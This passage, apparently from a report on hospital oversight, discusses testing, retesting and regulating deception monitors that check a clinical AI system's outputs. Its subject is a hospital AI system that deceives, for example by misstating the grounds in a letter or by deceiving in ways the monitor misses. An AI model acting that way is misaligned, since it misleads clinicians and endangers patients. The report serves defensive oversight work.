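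The trial should also count overrides, with reviewers judging which ones were justified. Measuring how often staff notice deceptions in outputs without an alert would show whether the absence of an alert falsely reassures them. An independent committee should watch for harm from delayed outputs and be able to stop the trial. A trial of a near-hard stop on a drug combination was stopped because the alert delayed necessary treatment.

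Pharmacists who cover several wards could carry habits from one kind of alert to the other, so each group would need its own reviewers. A test with planted deceptions would be a cheaper first step and could produce results in days, but it would not show how staff behave after months of false alerts.

### Retesting after a change

A good result applies only to the combination of AI system, monitor and documents that the hospital tested. How much work the hospital has to repeat depends on what has changed.

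| Change | What the hospital can reuse | What it has to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New thresholds, same monitor | Stored scores and labels | Recalculate the results, then confirm them on new outputs |
| New version of the monitor | Stored outputs and labels | Rescore the outputs and reset the thresholds |
| New version of the AI system | The labelling rules | Run silently on new outputs, with new labels |
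| New template, task or language | Results for unaffected documents | Sample and label the affected documents |

A new version of the AI system requires the most work, because it may deceive more or less often than the old one, or in new ways. If the monitor reads the AI system's activations, developers will probably have to refit the monitor too, because its weights were fitted to the old version's activations.

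The hospital can retest only if it knows about the change. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*. This guidance recommends clear channels through which suppliers tell hospitals about model updates that may call for an unplanned performance check. A hospital could go further and require notice in its contract, so that it can test the new version before clinicians use it.

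Alert counts give some warning of an unannounced change. The imaginary hospital has about 210 high alerts a week, and the count would usually vary between about 180 and 240 by chance alone. A lower count could mean that the AI system has become more honest or that it is deceiving in ways the monitor misses. The hospital can tell which only by reviewing a random sample of low-level outputs. Reviewing 100 a week would take just over eight hours. If reviewers found no deception in a year, the hospital could be fairly confident that the rate was below about 0.06%, or six missed deceptions a day.

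These reviews have to continue after the alerts go live, because staff will then mostly check flagged outputs and the bias that the silent run avoided will return.

The stored labels also become less reliable for testing the more they are reused. Chen, Lu and Simonetti warn that a model can look better than it is if developers repeatedly test it on the same data. The hospital should choose thresholds using one set of labelled outputs and test them on another that the supplier has never seen, adding new outputs to both sets over time.

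### Whether a monitor is a medical device

US law excludes some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for this exclusion. Software must meet all four. None of the guidance's examples is a program that checks another AI system's output, so the second column below is this report's interpretation.

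| Criterion | How a deception monitor might fare |
|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory tests or the body | Probably meets it, because it analyses text or a language model's activations |
| Displays or analyses medical information | Unclear. A discharge summary is medical information, but activations may not be |
| Supports or gives recommendations to health professionals about prevention, diagnosis or treatment | Unclear. A warning that a letter may misstate its grounds concerns the software, and an automatic hold goes beyond a recommendation |
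| Lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation independently | Depends on the alert. A pharmacist can check a missing log entry but not a bare score |

A monitor that fails one of the criteria is not necessarily a device. The exclusion matters only for software that would otherwise fit the definition, for instance because it is meant to support diagnosis or treatment. A supplier could argue that the monitor's purpose is instead to check whether another program describes its own work truthfully. That argument would be harder to make if the supplier advertised the monitor as a way to prevent drug interactions.

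In the FDA's examples, drug-interaction warnings can fall outside the definition of a device, but software that alerts staff to sepsis or to signs of deterioration in hourly measurements is a device. An important reason for the difference is that people under time pressure rely too much on automated suggestions, so the FDA does not accept that professionals can independently review a recommendation when they have to make a critical decision quickly.

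Different alert levels from the same monitor might therefore raise different questions. A log entry that a central team reads the next day is not urgent, but an alert that stops a nurse from giving ibuprofen within the hour probably is, and may count as supporting a time-critical decision.

Some deception alerts may not have to meet the FDA's device requirements, according to its *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of an online meeting in March. Alerts and software based on a language model can both fall outside the definition of a device if they meet all four criteria. The FDA also does not intend to enforce its device requirements for software that gives a single risk score, if a single score is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Suppliers who are unsure can request a decision from the agency through a 513(g) request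 or discuss the criteria with it through a Q-Submission. A hospital should ask whether its supplier has done either.

An amending law has postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act included many medical devices in that group, along with AI used as a safety component of one. A monitor built into a diagnostic AI system might count as a safety component, but a separate program that checks appointment letters probably would not. A European hospital would need legal advice on its own case.

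The Joint Commission and CHAI's voluntary guidance covers AI tools for documentation and administration as well as clinical care, so US hospitals can follow it without knowing whether a monitor counts as a medical device. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask suppliers how they tested a tool, test it on local data where possible and check for bias in the populations they serve. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that only help with paperwork. The guidance also encourages hospitals to report AI safety events confidentially to an independent organisation. These reports could help detect deception, because a fault that one hospital sees once a month may be obvious in the combined reports of a hundred hospitals.

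The Joint Commission now also offers a voluntary certification, which covers how an organisation governs and monitors its AI. Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey network, announced in *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) that it was the first to earn the certification. The certification does not validate individual products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*, so a certified hospital would still have to test its own deception alerts.
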